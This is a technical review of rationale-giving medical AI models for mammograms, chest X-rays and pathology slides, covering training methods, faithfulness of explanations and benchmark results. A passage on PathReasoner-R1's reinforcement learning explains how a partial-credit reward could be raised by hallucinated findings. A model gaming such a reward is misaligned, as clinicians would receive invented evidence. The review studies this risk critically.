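| Generated sentences | Training on $L_D$ alone | Training on $L_D + 2L_C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Public mammograms: novel | 4.13% | 43.80% |
| Public mammograms: unique | 64.46% | 93.39% |
| Hospital mammograms: novel | 8.16% | 65.99% |
| Hospital mammograms: unique | 11.56% | 54.42% |

A novel sentence does not occur in the training set, and a unique sentence appears only once in the generator's output. So even the improved generator copied more than half of its sentences for the public mammograms from the training set, though it now produced a different sentence for almost every mass.

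Novelty also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a garbled sentence counts as novel. Similarity to the reference sentences improved only slightly. BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words, rose from 0.049 to 0.059 on the public set. Lee and colleagues do not report how often the sentences described the shape and margin correctly, which would be more useful.

A more basic problem for faithfulness is that the constraint pulls the text towards the radiologist's codes, regardless of what the classifier extracted from the image. Suppose the classifier misses the spikes around a mass and labels it benign. The training still rewards the generator for mentioning sharp lines. The resulting sentence would describe the mass correctly, and could alert a careful reader to the error because sharp lines don't fit a benign diagnosis, but it would give a false account of why the classifier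 chose "benign".

### Training both parts together

In their 2022 chest X-ray work, Kayser and colleagues allowed errors in the text to change the classifier as well. Their system has two parts, a classifier $M_T$ and a generator $M_E$:

$$M_T(x) = Y, \qquad M_E(x_{\text{rep}}, Y, p_j) = e_j$$

Here $x$ is the film, $Y$ the classifier's table of predictions, $x_{\text{rep}}$ its internal features, $p_j$ the name of the diagnosis to explain and $e_j$ the rationale. For the example film, $p_j$ would be "pneumonia", and $Y$ would include its probability of 0.77. If the classifier also marks pleural effusion as uncertain, the generator runs again with that diagnosis as $p_j$.

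During training, the system works out how each number in the network contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. In its simplest form, the adjustment to a number $\theta$ in the shared layers is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{diagnosis}}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A frozen classifier receives neither correction while the generator learns, whereas here it receives both. Kayser and colleagues reason that this forces the classifier to learn features that "embed the correct reasoning for each diagnosis".

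The text error pushes the shared features to contain the information needed to write the sentence, such as the presence and position of a consolidation, but nothing makes the diagnosis depend on those features. With 1,024 features per cell, some could respond to the lettering in the corner of the image and raise the pneumonia score, while others respond to the consolidation and supply the sentence. The text and diagnosis errors would both be low, but the rationale would leave out the real reason for the diagnosis. Joint training may make this less likely, because the diagnosis can also use the features learned for the text, but that needs testing.

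In training, the generator receives the true labels from the radiologist's report, so it only explains correct diagnoses, but in use it receives the classifier's predictions. If the classifier wrongly predicts pneumonia, the generator will tend to write what a radiologist would write about a patient who has it. The automatic scores can't reveal this problem, because Kayser and colleagues scored only rationales for correctly predicted labels (between 490 and 560 rationales, depending on the model). The scores therefore leave out wrong diagnoses, the cases where a clinician most needs a good rationale.

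#### Does explaining cost accuracy?

Kayser and colleagues combined the same classifier, DenseNet-121, with three different generators, and also tested the classifier without one. They give AUC on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | AUC | Difference from the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 65.2 | |
| With RATCHET, a transformer designed for chest X-ray text | 66.4 | +1.2 |
| With TieNet, an LSTM with attention | 64.6 | −0.6 |
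| With DPT, which uses the general language model GPT-2 | 62.5 | −2.7 |

(A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models.)

One joint model did better than the plain classifier and two did worse. Kayser and colleagues point to RATCHET as evidence that learning to explain can improve diagnosis. But they give no spread over repeated training runs, and differences of around one point could easily be due to chance. They also chose the joint models' training settings using a combined score for diagnosis and text, which may have lowered diagnostic accuracy somewhat. The results suggest that learning to explain need not make a classifier noticeably worse, but that a poor choice of generator might. Kayser and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 was too large and relied on everyday knowledge that helps little with medical text.

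In the master's thesis *Multimodal Modeling of Chest X-rays*, Blasko (2024) found another hint that training on rationales helps diagnosis. Blasko trained a DenseNet-121 to help write rationales, then reused it in an ordinary classifier, which reached an average AUC of 0.693 over seven diagnoses. The same design reached 0.669 when it started from standard chest X-ray weights. However, the first network had also had extra training on this dataset's X-rays, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from the rationales.

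#### Decoding both outputs from the same numbers

Spinks and Moens (2019), in *Justifying Diagnosis Decisions by Deep Neural Networks*, tied the two outputs more closely. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to turn a line such as "cardiomegaly: heart size slightly elevated" (cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart) into 300 numbers. A second network learned to generate a chest X-ray from these numbers plus 100 random ones, which account for visual details missing from the text. A third network, $I$, learned to do the reverse, turning an X-ray into the numbers.

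To diagnose a new film, the system applies $I$ and decodes the result into words. The first word is the diagnosis, and the rest is the justification. The training error for $I$ is

$$L_I = \log_{10}(\text{epoch}+1)\,L_{\text{diagnosis}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{embedding}}$$

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The image term is small if the film that the system redraws from its numbers looks like the original. The embedding term is small if $I$ recovers the numbers the system used to draw a film. The logarithm gives the diagnosis little weight at first. This weight reaches 1 at epoch 9 and 2 at epoch 99.

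On films that were either normal or showed cardiomegaly, the system was right 90.6% of the time, slightly less often than the best of six ordinary classifiers, which reached 91.9%. But a system that always answered "normal" would have been right about 84% of the time, because about 84% of the films were normal.

In this design, the text can only use information from the film that is also in the numbers behind the diagnosis, but it can still misstate the reasons for the diagnosis. The decoder writes the justification after the label, and once it has produced "cardiomegaly", it is likely to add a phrase about a large heart whatever the film looks like. With only two possible answers, it is hard to tell whether such a phrase is based on the film or just follows from the label.

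Three clinicians rated how well the system's evidence explained the diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. It averaged 2.39, clearly better than the 1.31 for saliency maps but still below the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The ratings don't reflect the text alone, because the system also draws an X-ray of how the patient's chest would look with the nearest alternative diagnosis. To do so, it adjusts the numbers that represent the original X-ray until they decode to the other diagnosis, while keeping the new image close to the original.

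### Explaining first and diagnosing from the explanation

Blasko's main system reverses the order. It builds on BLIP-2, a vision-language design that connects an image network to a large language model, and it covers seven diagnoses. For each film, the language model receives the prompt "Evidence for pneumonia" and writes a rationale, then does the same for the other six. As its training examples all explain diseases that the report treats as present or possible, it will argue for every disease, including those that the patient doesn't have. A critic network then measures how well each rationale fits the film. The system bases its diagnosis on that fit:

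$$p_\ell = \sigma\big(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_\ell)\big)$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the rationale for diagnosis $\ell$, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the critic's similarity score, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. For the example film, the system should report pneumonia if "consolidation in the right lower lobe" fits well, and reject pleural effusion if its rationale fits badly.

The critic first learns from real pairs of films and sentences. For a film $v_i$ and its own sentence $t_i$, one part of the training error is

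$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(v_i,t_j)/\tau}}$$

The sum runs over all the sentences in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula distinguishes between scores. The error is low when the film matches its own sentence much better than it matches the others. Blasko then trained the critic on its actual task, diagnosing from generated rationales.

A final stage used the diagnostic error to improve the generator too. A small change in the network usually doesn't change which word it chooses, so the error gives no direction for adjusting the network. Blasko therefore replaced the choice with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation that passes on a blend of possible words during training.

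The system's average AUC was 0.747 after training the critic and 0.750 after the final stage. DeepAUC, a strong classifier that gives no reasons, scored 0.747 on the same films. Blasko acknowledges that the improvement is small and says the aim was to match DeepAUC. So explaining before diagnosing need not reduce accuracy, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has about 8.5 billion parameters and must write seven rationales for each film.

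#### A model that never received the film

Blasko also trained a language model on the prompts and rationales without any images. Given only "Evidence for pneumonia", it wrote explanations that Blasko found convincing. Its BLEU-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, was 0.105, nearly half the main system's 0.231. A high text score is therefore weak evidence that a rationale relates to the image.

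The critic was meant to catch such empty explanations. Before the critic's diagnostic training, Blasko tested whether it could tell rationales paired with the right film from rationales paired with the wrong one. Its AUC was 0.85 on the main generator's rationales but only 0.55, close to chance, on those of the image-free model, which makes sense because that model's text contained nothing specific to the film.

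Blasko argues that the system's rationales are faithful by design, since the diagnosis comes from them. But the critic receives the film as well as the rationale, and the rationale usually names the disease. The critic could learn to check whether the film looks like pneumonia in general and ignore the sentence about the right lower lobe. The 0.55 result is some evidence against this, because the image-free rationales also named the disease and the critic gained little from it. However, diagnostic training came later, and it rewards the critic for using anything that helps, including the name. One could test this by giving the fully trained critic rationales that keep the disease name but take their evidence from another patient. If the diagnoses hardly changed, the critic would be making little use of the evidence.

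### Diagnosing from a selected part of the input

A stricter approach is to give the part of the network that makes the decision only the stated evidence. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) applies this approach to written documents. One network, the generator, selects words from the document without writing any of its own, and a second network, the encoder, makes the prediction from those words alone.

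For each word, $z_t$ is 1 if the generator keeps it and 0 if not. The two networks learn together to reduce this cost:

$$\lVert \mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the error in the prediction. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts how often the selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases. Take an invented line from a biopsy report: "Sections show breast tissue with irregular glands invading the surrounding fat." Selecting "irregular glands invading" takes three words and two switches (one start and one stop), while selecting "breast", "irregular" and "invading" takes three words and six switches. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$ in one experiment, which would make the penalties $7\lambda_1$ and $15\lambda_1$.

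This method needs no example rationales. Lei and colleagues tested it on beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95% and 80%. The corresponding figures for a standard attention model were 81%, 88% and 65%.

Training can be unstable because the generator has to try out selections at random, and a review of average length, about 145 words, has $2^{145}$ possible selections. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), which builds on the method, makes this point and relaxes the second term so that it penalizes only selections longer than a chosen length.

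The original paper contains no medical experiment. MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* (October 2016) says the researchers had applied the method to thousands of pathology reports on breast biopsies and were trying it on mammograms, where it would select regions of the image. It describes the biopsy work as unpublished and gives no results. Even if the method worked well, its input was a report by a pathologist who had already examined the tissue, and finding the reasons in such a report is much easier than finding them on a slide.

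Selection guarantees that the prediction uses only the selected words, but not that a reader will understand why they matter. Because the generator reads the whole document and is trained together with the encoder, the two could in principle learn a code in which the generator selects "tissue" for cancer and "sections" for a benign result. The beer results suggest that this did not happen there, since the selected words were mostly in relevant sentences.

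A more ordinary problem is that different kinds of evidence tend to occur together. Beers that look good also tend to get high ratings for smell, so a model could predict the smell rating from comments about appearance. Lei and colleagues had to pick out reviews in which the ratings were less closely related. The same problem arises in hospitals, where the sickest patients have more pneumonia and more X-rays taken at the bedside. A selection method might well choose the lettering in the corner of a bedside film as its evidence for pneumonia. No radiologist would find that plausible, but the selection would show that the model was relying on a shortcut.

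### Writing the diagnosis and the reasons as one text

Many recent vision-language models have no separate classifier, and the diagnosis is a word in the output. *GEMeX* (2024) is a typical example for chest X-rays. It trains LLaVA-Med, a general medical model, on questions that come with an answer, a written reason and a location on the film, all in one turn of dialogue.

If $d$ is the diagnosis and $r$ the reasons, such a model can write them in either order:

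$$p(d \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(r \mid x)\,p(d \mid x, r)$$

If the diagnosis comes before the reasons, the reasons can only justify it. Chain-of-thought models, including ChestX-Reasoner and most of the other reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, write the reasons first. The reasons can then influence the diagnosis, but they don't have to. The model still has access to the film $x$ when it writes the diagnosis $d$, so the word "pneumonia" may depend almost entirely on the film rather than on the reasons before it.

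Using one network for both the diagnosis and the explanation doesn't necessarily link them either. To get diagnoses from CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, Blasko asked whether each disease was present and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". For positive answers, Blasko used a separate prompt to request an explanation. That explanation need not depend on the features that led to the "yes".

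#### Adding retrieved knowledge

Some systems also look up medical facts and add them to the prompt. *LLaVA Needs More Knowledge* (Hamza, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known rationale system of this kind, KG-LLaVA, which was trained on the chest X-ray rationales from MIMIC-NLE. KG-LLaVA collects short statements from the training reports, such as "opacity suggestive of pneumonia". For a new film, it retrieves the statements whose numerical representations are most similar to the film's. The language model then writes a rationale from the image features, the diagnostic labels and the retrieved statements. Hamza and colleagues chose general statements over whole report sentences partly to protect patients' privacy.

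KG-LLaVA uses a vision-language model, but a small, separate classifier computes the diagnosis from the image features, so this is another diagnose-then-explain system. Its AUC is 83.0, far above RATCHET's 66.4. Hamza and colleagues credit their overall approach, but in their formulas the diagnosis doesn't depend on the retrieved statements, so retrieval can't explain the higher AUC. A better image network is a more likely explanation.

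Retrieval also made little difference to the large model's text. CIDEr, a measure of overlap with the reference that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, was 60.1 without retrieval and 62.2 with it. For Med-XPT, a smaller system built on GPT-2, retrieval raised the score from 17.4 to 62.7. Perhaps the larger model had already learned from its training sentences that opacities suggest pneumonia, while the smaller one had to get this from retrieval.

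Retrieval creates another way for the rationale to be unfaithful to the classifier's decision. The classifier diagnoses pneumonia without using the retrieved statements, which come from other patients' reports, and the language model then receives them as a ready-made reason. The rationale may cite an opacity because the retrieval step supplied one, even if the classifier responded to the lettering. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a study of chest X-ray reports, notes that just adding retrieved findings to the prompt gives a model no way to check them against the patient's film. It finds that retrieval causes more unsupported findings than the errors models make without it.

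*CliQ-RRG* (2026) puts even more steps between the film and the final text. It predicts disease labels and drafts a report from the film, then uses both to search a graph of medical knowledge. A version of Llama 3, a text-only language model, turns the draft and the retrieved links into questions and answers and a short summary. Because Llama 3 has no access to the film, it can give good medical reasons for a wrong diagnosis if the first stage gets a label wrong.

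## Training rationale-giving models for pathology slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, and a digital scan of one slice can hold billions of pixels. For example, a scan of 100,000 by 80,000 pixels, with each pixel covering 0.25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), covers 25 by 20 millimetres. Shrinking this scan to a thumbnail 1,000 pixels wide makes each pixel cover 25 micrometres, which is wider than most cell nuclei. Cutting it into squares of 224 by 224 pixels keeps the nuclei visible but produces about 160,000 squares, each only 56 micrometres wide.

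Pathologists also examine a slide at different scales, using high magnification to count dividing cells and a wider view to check whether a tumour has broken out of the ducts. Their report then describes the slide as a whole. "Numerous mitotic figures" (dividing cells) could refer to any of the 160,000 squares, while a chest X-ray report usually names at least a lung or a lobe. A network can therefore learn what breast cancer reports tend to mention without learning where on the slide to find it.

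### Early work on bladder cancer

*MDNet* (2017), by Zizhao Zhang and colleagues, avoided the problem of scale by using small images. Its training and test data were 1,000 images cut from the slides of 32 patients. For each image, pathologists described five features of the cells, such as how crowded they were and how much their nuclei varied, and gave a conclusion. An image network and an LSTM learned together to produce these descriptions, along with a map of the network's attention.

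Two years later, Zizhao Zhang, Chen and colleagues extended the idea to whole slides in *Pathologist-level interpretable whole-slide cancer diagnosis with deep learning* (2019). In their system, a scanner network found likely tumour regions, a diagnostic network described the cells in each region, and an aggregator network combined the results into a diagnosis for the slide. With 913 slides from patients with bladder cancer, the system matched the diagnostic performance of 17 pathologists. This comparison did not cover the descriptions. Both projects needed pathologists to write descriptions specifically for training.

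### Supervised training on partial chains

Jiang and colleagues used PathReasoner, their corpus of GPT-4o reasoning chains, to train a model called PathReasoner-R1. They started from SlideChat, an existing vision-language model for whole slides. A frozen network converts each 224-pixel square of the slide into features, and a second network, LongNet, combines them. A language model receives the combined features and writes its observations, reasoning and answer, in that order.

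The first stage of training is supervised, which means that the model learns to reproduce reference text. Jiang and colleagues cut each reasoning chain at every step, so a chain with steps $s_1,\dots,s_L$ yields $L$ examples. In each one the model receives the slide $x$, the question $q$ and the steps before the cut, and has to write the remaining steps and the answer. If $y$ is that missing text, the error is

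$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, q, s_1,\dots,s_{m-1}, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the next word. For a breast cancer with a Nottingham grade of III, one example might supply the scores for tubules and nuclei and leave the model to add the score for dividing cells, the total and the grade. This turned 20,153 training samples into about 200,000.

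The method trains the model to continue an argument from any point, but the earlier steps come from the reference and are always correct. In use, the model has to continue from its own steps, including any mistakes. The later the cut, the more the given text determines what comes next. A model given "no tubules, very abnormal nuclei, many dividing cells" can write "grade III" without any information from the slide.

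### Reinforcement learning, with one reward worked by hand

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Jiang and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation:

1. The model writes a group of different answers to the same question about the same slide.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score $R_i$.
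3. The method compares each score with the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

Two safeguards keep the changes small. If $r_i$ is the new probability of an answer divided by its old one, the quantity to maximise is

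$$\min\big(r_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, a good answer earns no further credit once it has become 20% more probable. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen copy of itself.

The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{semantic}} + \alpha R_{\text{entity}}$$

The format reward is 1 if the answer has its observations, reasoning and conclusion in the right places, and 0 otherwise. For the semantic reward, GPT-4o compares the answer with the reference and gives a score between 0 and 1. The entity reward measures how well the named findings match those in the reference:

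$$R_{\text{entity}} = \frac{2\,I}{|E_{\text{pred}}| + |E_{\text{ref}}|}, \qquad I = |E_{\text{pred}} \cap E_{\text{ref}}| + \beta \sum_{e\ \text{unmatched}} \max_{e'} \mathrm{sim}(e,e')$$

Here $E_{\text{pred}}$ and $E_{\text{ref}}$ are the sets of predicted and reference findings. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) A predicted finding with no exact match gets partial credit based on its similarity to the closest reference finding, measured with BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

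In an invented example, the reference lists four findings: absent tubules, nuclear pleomorphism (nuclei of varied size and shape), mitotic figures and stromal invasion (spread into the supporting tissue). The model lists nuclear pleomorphism, stromal invasion and "mitoses". The first two match exactly, and "mitoses" has a similarity of 0.9 to "mitotic figures". With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Jiang and colleagues found best, $I = 2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 2.45$, and the entity reward is $2 \times 2.45 / (3 + 4) = 0.70$. If the format is right and GPT-4o gives 0.8 for meaning, the total with $\alpha = 1$ is $1 + 0.8 + 0.70 = 2.5$.

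Suppose the other three answers in the group score 2.2, 1.9 and 1.0. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the four advantages are about 1.07, 0.53, 0 and −1.60. Training makes the first answer more probable and the last one much less probable.

Jiang and colleagues expect the entity reward to suppress hallucinated findings, but the partial credit weakens this effect. If the model adds a fourth finding that is not on the slide but has a similarity of 0.8 to some reference finding, the reward becomes $2 \times 2.85 / 8 = 0.71$, slightly higher than before. With $\beta = 0.5$, an invented finding raises the reward whenever its similarity exceeds the current reward. This is a real risk because language networks often give similar representations to phrases with opposite meanings, such as "tubules present" and "tubules absent".

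All three rewards depend only on text. The format reward checks the layout, and the other two compare the model's words with reference words. The model can increase its reward by extracting better information from the slide, but also by learning which findings usually accompany a diagnosis. No reward depends on whether the stated findings led to the answer.

### What the training achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested the model on several outside sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage:

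| Test | SlideChat | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast slides: tumour type | 90.2 | 88.2 | 90.2 |
| Breast slides: grade | 23.1 | 45.1 | 52.2 |
| Breast slides: subtype | 17.5 | 23.8 | 32.4 |
| Slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas | 75.4 | 68.0 | 74.7 |
| WSI-VQA, a set of slide questions | 54.8 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| CPTAC, a separate tumour collection | 48.8 | 69.2 | 75.0 |

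Reinforcement learning improved on supervised training in every row. The gains over SlideChat were large for grading, where explicit scoring rules exist, and for CPTAC. On three of the other tests, supervised training made the model worse, and reinforcement learning brought it roughly back to SlideChat's original level.

The entity reward seems to account for much of the improvement. On the Cancer Genome Atlas slides, reinforcement learning reached only 69.2% without it and 72.0% with credit for exact matches alone. So rewarding a model for naming the right findings can also improve its answers, although these results don't show whether the model got those findings from the slide.

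The evidence about the reasoning is weaker. GPT-4o rated PathReasoner-R1's reasoning chains at 4.87 for coherence and 2.54 for agreement with the reference chains. Jiang and colleagues describe a 0.81-point lead in agreement as 8.1%, which implies a scale that runs to 10. If so, the chains agree poorly with the references, though they scored higher than every competitor's. GPT-4o also wrote the reference chains and scored the answers during training, so a model that learned to imitate GPT-4o's output would do well on this measure.

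One printed answer correctly diagnoses an invasive breast cancer of no special type. In its reasoning, the model rules out the special types because the tissue lacks mucin pools, papillary structures and squamous features, but its observations list only what is present and don't mention checking for any of these. A general-purpose model given a thumbnail of the slide reached the same diagnosis, using the older name, invasive ductal carcinoma.

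### Changing the prompt and leaving the network alone

In *Adaptive diagnostic reasoning framework for pathology with multimodal large language models*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) present RECAP-PATH, a system that uses a general-purpose model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and changes only its instructions. Unlike reinforcement learning, this approach doesn't require thousands of reference texts or access to the model's weights.

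The system calls the model twice for each image $x$. A description prompt $q$ asks for the visible features and their diagnostic significance, and a fixed classification prompt $p$ then asks for the diagnosis:

$$s = \mathrm{MLLM}(x, q), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{MLLM}(x, [p, s])$$

The learning consists of improving $q$:

1. The model describes and classifies a small set of labelled images.
2. It receives some of the images it got wrong and writes an account of what went wrong.
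3. It uses this account to write new versions of the description prompt.
4. The system scores all the versions, keeps the best four and starts again.

In the first phase, the score measures vocabulary. The number of biomedical terms in a prompt and the number of those terms that appear in no other prompt are each divided by the highest value among the candidates, then added together. A prompt with 12 terms out of a maximum of 15, and 5 unique terms out of a maximum of 10, would score $0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3$. In the second phase, the score is the accuracy on the labelled images.

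For the main experiment, Hong and colleagues used 30 labelled images per class. Accuracy in telling normal breast tissue from invasive cancer rose from 71.9% to 91.3% after about six rounds. Accuracy also rose from 82.5% to 87.8% in telling invasive cancer from ductal carcinoma in situ, which is still confined to the ducts, and from 60.3% to 77.8% in sorting images into all three groups. The gains also depend on the model. On the first task, GPT-4o improved from 52.3% to 80.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which a hospital could run on its own computers, improved only from 55.5% to 67.0%.

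A plain classifier built on the features of CLIP, an image-and-text network, reached 92.5% without giving reasons. With about 80 test images per class, its score differed from the rationale-giving model's by roughly two images, so giving rationales reduced accuracy little, if at all, here. Human-written definitions did worse, at 86.0%. The final prompt covered invasion, tissue architecture, nuclei, the surrounding tissue and dividing cells. Pathologists use all of these criteria, but nobody had listed them for the model.

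The vocabulary phase more than doubled the variety of terms in the final prompt, but optimising for accuracy alone gave similar accuracy. Hong and colleagues value the phase because it made the descriptions better structured and more detailed. Such descriptions are more plausible and perhaps easier to check, but a longer list of features also has more chances to include one that isn't on the slide.

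#### Does the diagnosis depend on the description?

Like the critic in Blasko's system, the classification step also receives the image, so it could work without using the text. The experiment gives some evidence that it does use the text. The network's weights and the classification prompt stay the same throughout, so by Hong and colleagues' formulas, the improvement from 71.9% to 91.3% must come from the descriptions.

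This is better evidence of a link than most rationale systems can provide, but it doesn't identify which part of the description matters. The description prompt asks for diagnostic significance, so the text may include a phrase like "consistent with invasive carcinoma", which the second call could copy while ignoring the nuclei and glands. Removing every statement of significance from the descriptions, and leaving only the visible features, would help to determine whether the second call uses those features or copies the verdict.

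Three board-certified pathologists reviewed the descriptions without knowing which version of the system had written them. Hong and colleagues used the pathologists' comments to revise the prompts, and the ratings for clinical coherence rose by nearly 20%. The comparison uses only nine evaluations, three from each pathologist, and it partly tests whether the system followed the reviewers' advice. Hong and colleagues present the rationales as material for experts to verify, not as "an infallible window" into the model's decisions.

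RECAP-PATH needs a separate prompt for each new dataset, and a vendor can change the underlying model without notice. It also works on image crops that someone has already selected, so it does not have to find the evidence on a slide itself. Most of its mistakes came from crops that showed too little tissue or contained imaging faults.

### Answering without the slide

A pathology model can describe tissue convincingly even when much of its accuracy comes from the wording of the question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* by giving 18 models the same questions with and without the images. Across five existing benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro answered 76.0% of questions correctly with images and 53.5% without them, compared with 32.2% expected from random choice.

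Zhang and colleagues looked especially closely at Patho-R1, a pathology model that some of them had developed and trained with reinforcement learning to reason about image regions. It is based on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On a small test set from the PathMMU benchmark, pathology training raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images but by 17.3 points without them. The researchers conclude that training on pathology can improve a model's answers without improving its use of the image as much. They call this the "domain training illusion".

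The results on the full PathMMU test set are less dramatic:

| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 30.5% | 21.1 |
| Small test set | Patho-R1 | 63.1% | 47.8% | 15.3 |
| Full test set | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.7% | 31.0% | 17.7 |
| Full test set | Patho-R1 | 62.9% | 44.6% | 18.3 |

On the full set, the image helps Patho-R1 slightly more than it helps the base model. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the image adds 12.6 points for the base model and 11.6 for Patho-R1. Patho-R1's large improvement at answering without an image is a robust finding, but the evidence that it makes less use of images is mixed.

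The difference between the two conditions is also an imperfect measure, because a model might rely on the image when it has one but still guess the answer correctly without it. Replacing the image with one from another question is a more direct test, because the wrong image can mislead a model that relies on it. On the small test set, this reduced Patho-R1's accuracy by about 19 points, to about 44%, compared with a loss of about 17 points for its base model. PathGen-LLaVA, another pathology model, lost only about 6 points, falling from 62.6% to about 57%, so its answers to most questions hardly depended on whether it had the right tissue.

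Zhang and colleagues asked reasoning models to describe the cells, tissues and staining in the image, and kept the same instructions when they removed the image. Any such description in a model's rationale would then have been invented, even where the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues scored only the answers, so they give no figure for how often models described an image they had not been given.

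Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, PathBind, to make guessing harder. They began with 13,139 existing questions and removed those that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro could answer from the text. They also removed questions that at least three of five other language models could answer. Pathologists then chose 1,500 of the remaining 6,356 questions, and the researchers added 600 from a private teaching atlas.

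Four pathology or medical models could be compared with their general-purpose base models on these questions. All four were more accurate than their base models when given images, but the benefit from the image grew in only two of them, by 4.1 and 2.9 points. It shrank by 0.6 points for Patho-R1 and by 1.3 for another model. The filtering had not removed all the text clues, since Gemini-3-Pro still answered 54.2% of the new questions correctly without an image, where chance would give 25%.

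### What attention maps can and cannot prove

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models' attention matched regions that experts had marked. They asked each model to locate a feature, such as a cluster of tumour cells, and recorded how strongly the words for that feature attended to each part of the image. They averaged the weights over the middle third of the network's layers and kept the top 20% of the image as the attended region. Two measures compare this region $M$ with the expert's box $B$:

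$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Patho-R1 scored lower than its base model on one part of PathVG, an existing set of marked regions. Its intersection over union (IoU) was 14.9%, compared with 18.6% for the base model, and its recall was 51.0%, compared with 61.5%.

These figures understate how well the models' attention matches the boxes, because the attended region is much larger than the typical box. In the reviewed set that Zhang and colleagues drew from PathVG, the typical box covers only 4.8% of the image, whereas the attended region always covers 20%. If the attended region contained the whole box, the IoU would still be only $4.8/20 = 24\%$. A region placed at random would have an IoU of about 4% and a recall of about 20%. Both models' attention is therefore well above chance, and the comparison between them is more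 informative than the absolute numbers. On the reviewed set, the attention of two of the four trained models matched the boxes better than the base model's did, while that of Patho-R1 and one other matched them worse.

Attention weights show how strongly one position in the network draws on another, but not what information it passes on or whether that information affects the answer. Earlier layers may already have mixed information from several parts of the image, and the information that determines the answer may take a different route through the network. A model can therefore put a high weight on a tumour without basing its diagnosis on it, or base its diagnosis on the tumour even though the attention map is diffuse.

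This experiment also can't show which region produced a particular diagnosis, because the maps come from asking the model to locate a named feature, not from its answer to a diagnostic question. They could still show that a model is poor at linking a term to a region. One could test whether the marked region affected a diagnosis by covering it and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Zhang and colleagues found two other signs of weak links between words and regions. In every model they measured, attention was spread almost evenly over the image. Asking about different features also tended to produce similar maps. They don't treat diffuse attention alone as a failure, because they acknowledge that the standard attention formula naturally spreads its weights. The similarity between maps is hard to interpret because the alternative features came from other images, and if a feature is not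 in the picture, attention has no correct place to go.

### Tying statements to measurements

A model's reasons are easier to check when it has to give numbers. In *See, Measure, and Reason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study, several of the same researchers trained a model called ASPECT to count cells before answering. In one test question, the model must identify which quarter of an image has the most lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) for its area, and whether lymphocytes make up a low, medium or high share of the cells there. The correct answer is the lower right quarter, with a low share, because 7 of the 29 nuclei there (24%) belong to lymphocytes.

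Gemini-3.1-Pro also answered "lower right, low", but it reported 12 lymphocytes among 47 nuclei. Both counts are badly wrong, and the answer is right only because their ratio happens to be close to the true one. Readers could not detect this error from a descriptive rationale such as "few lymphocytes are present".

ASPECT starts from the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B and adds 14 special positions to its output, which come before the text. Eight of them learn to carry information about the appearance of the tissue, and the other six about its cells. During supervised training, additional networks try to recover known facts from these positions, including the number of cells of each type. If $n_k$ is the true number of type $k$ and $\ell_k$ the prediction, the main part of the counting error is

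$$L_{\text{count}} = \sum_k \mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\ell_k,\ \log(1+n_k)\big)$$

SmoothL1 is a standard measure of the distance between two numbers. The logarithm makes the error depend on proportions. Predicting 10 cells when there are 5 gives a distance of 0.61, but predicting 105 when there are 100 gives only 0.05. The counts come from nuclei labelled individually by experts or in earlier projects or, for some images, from automatic detection.

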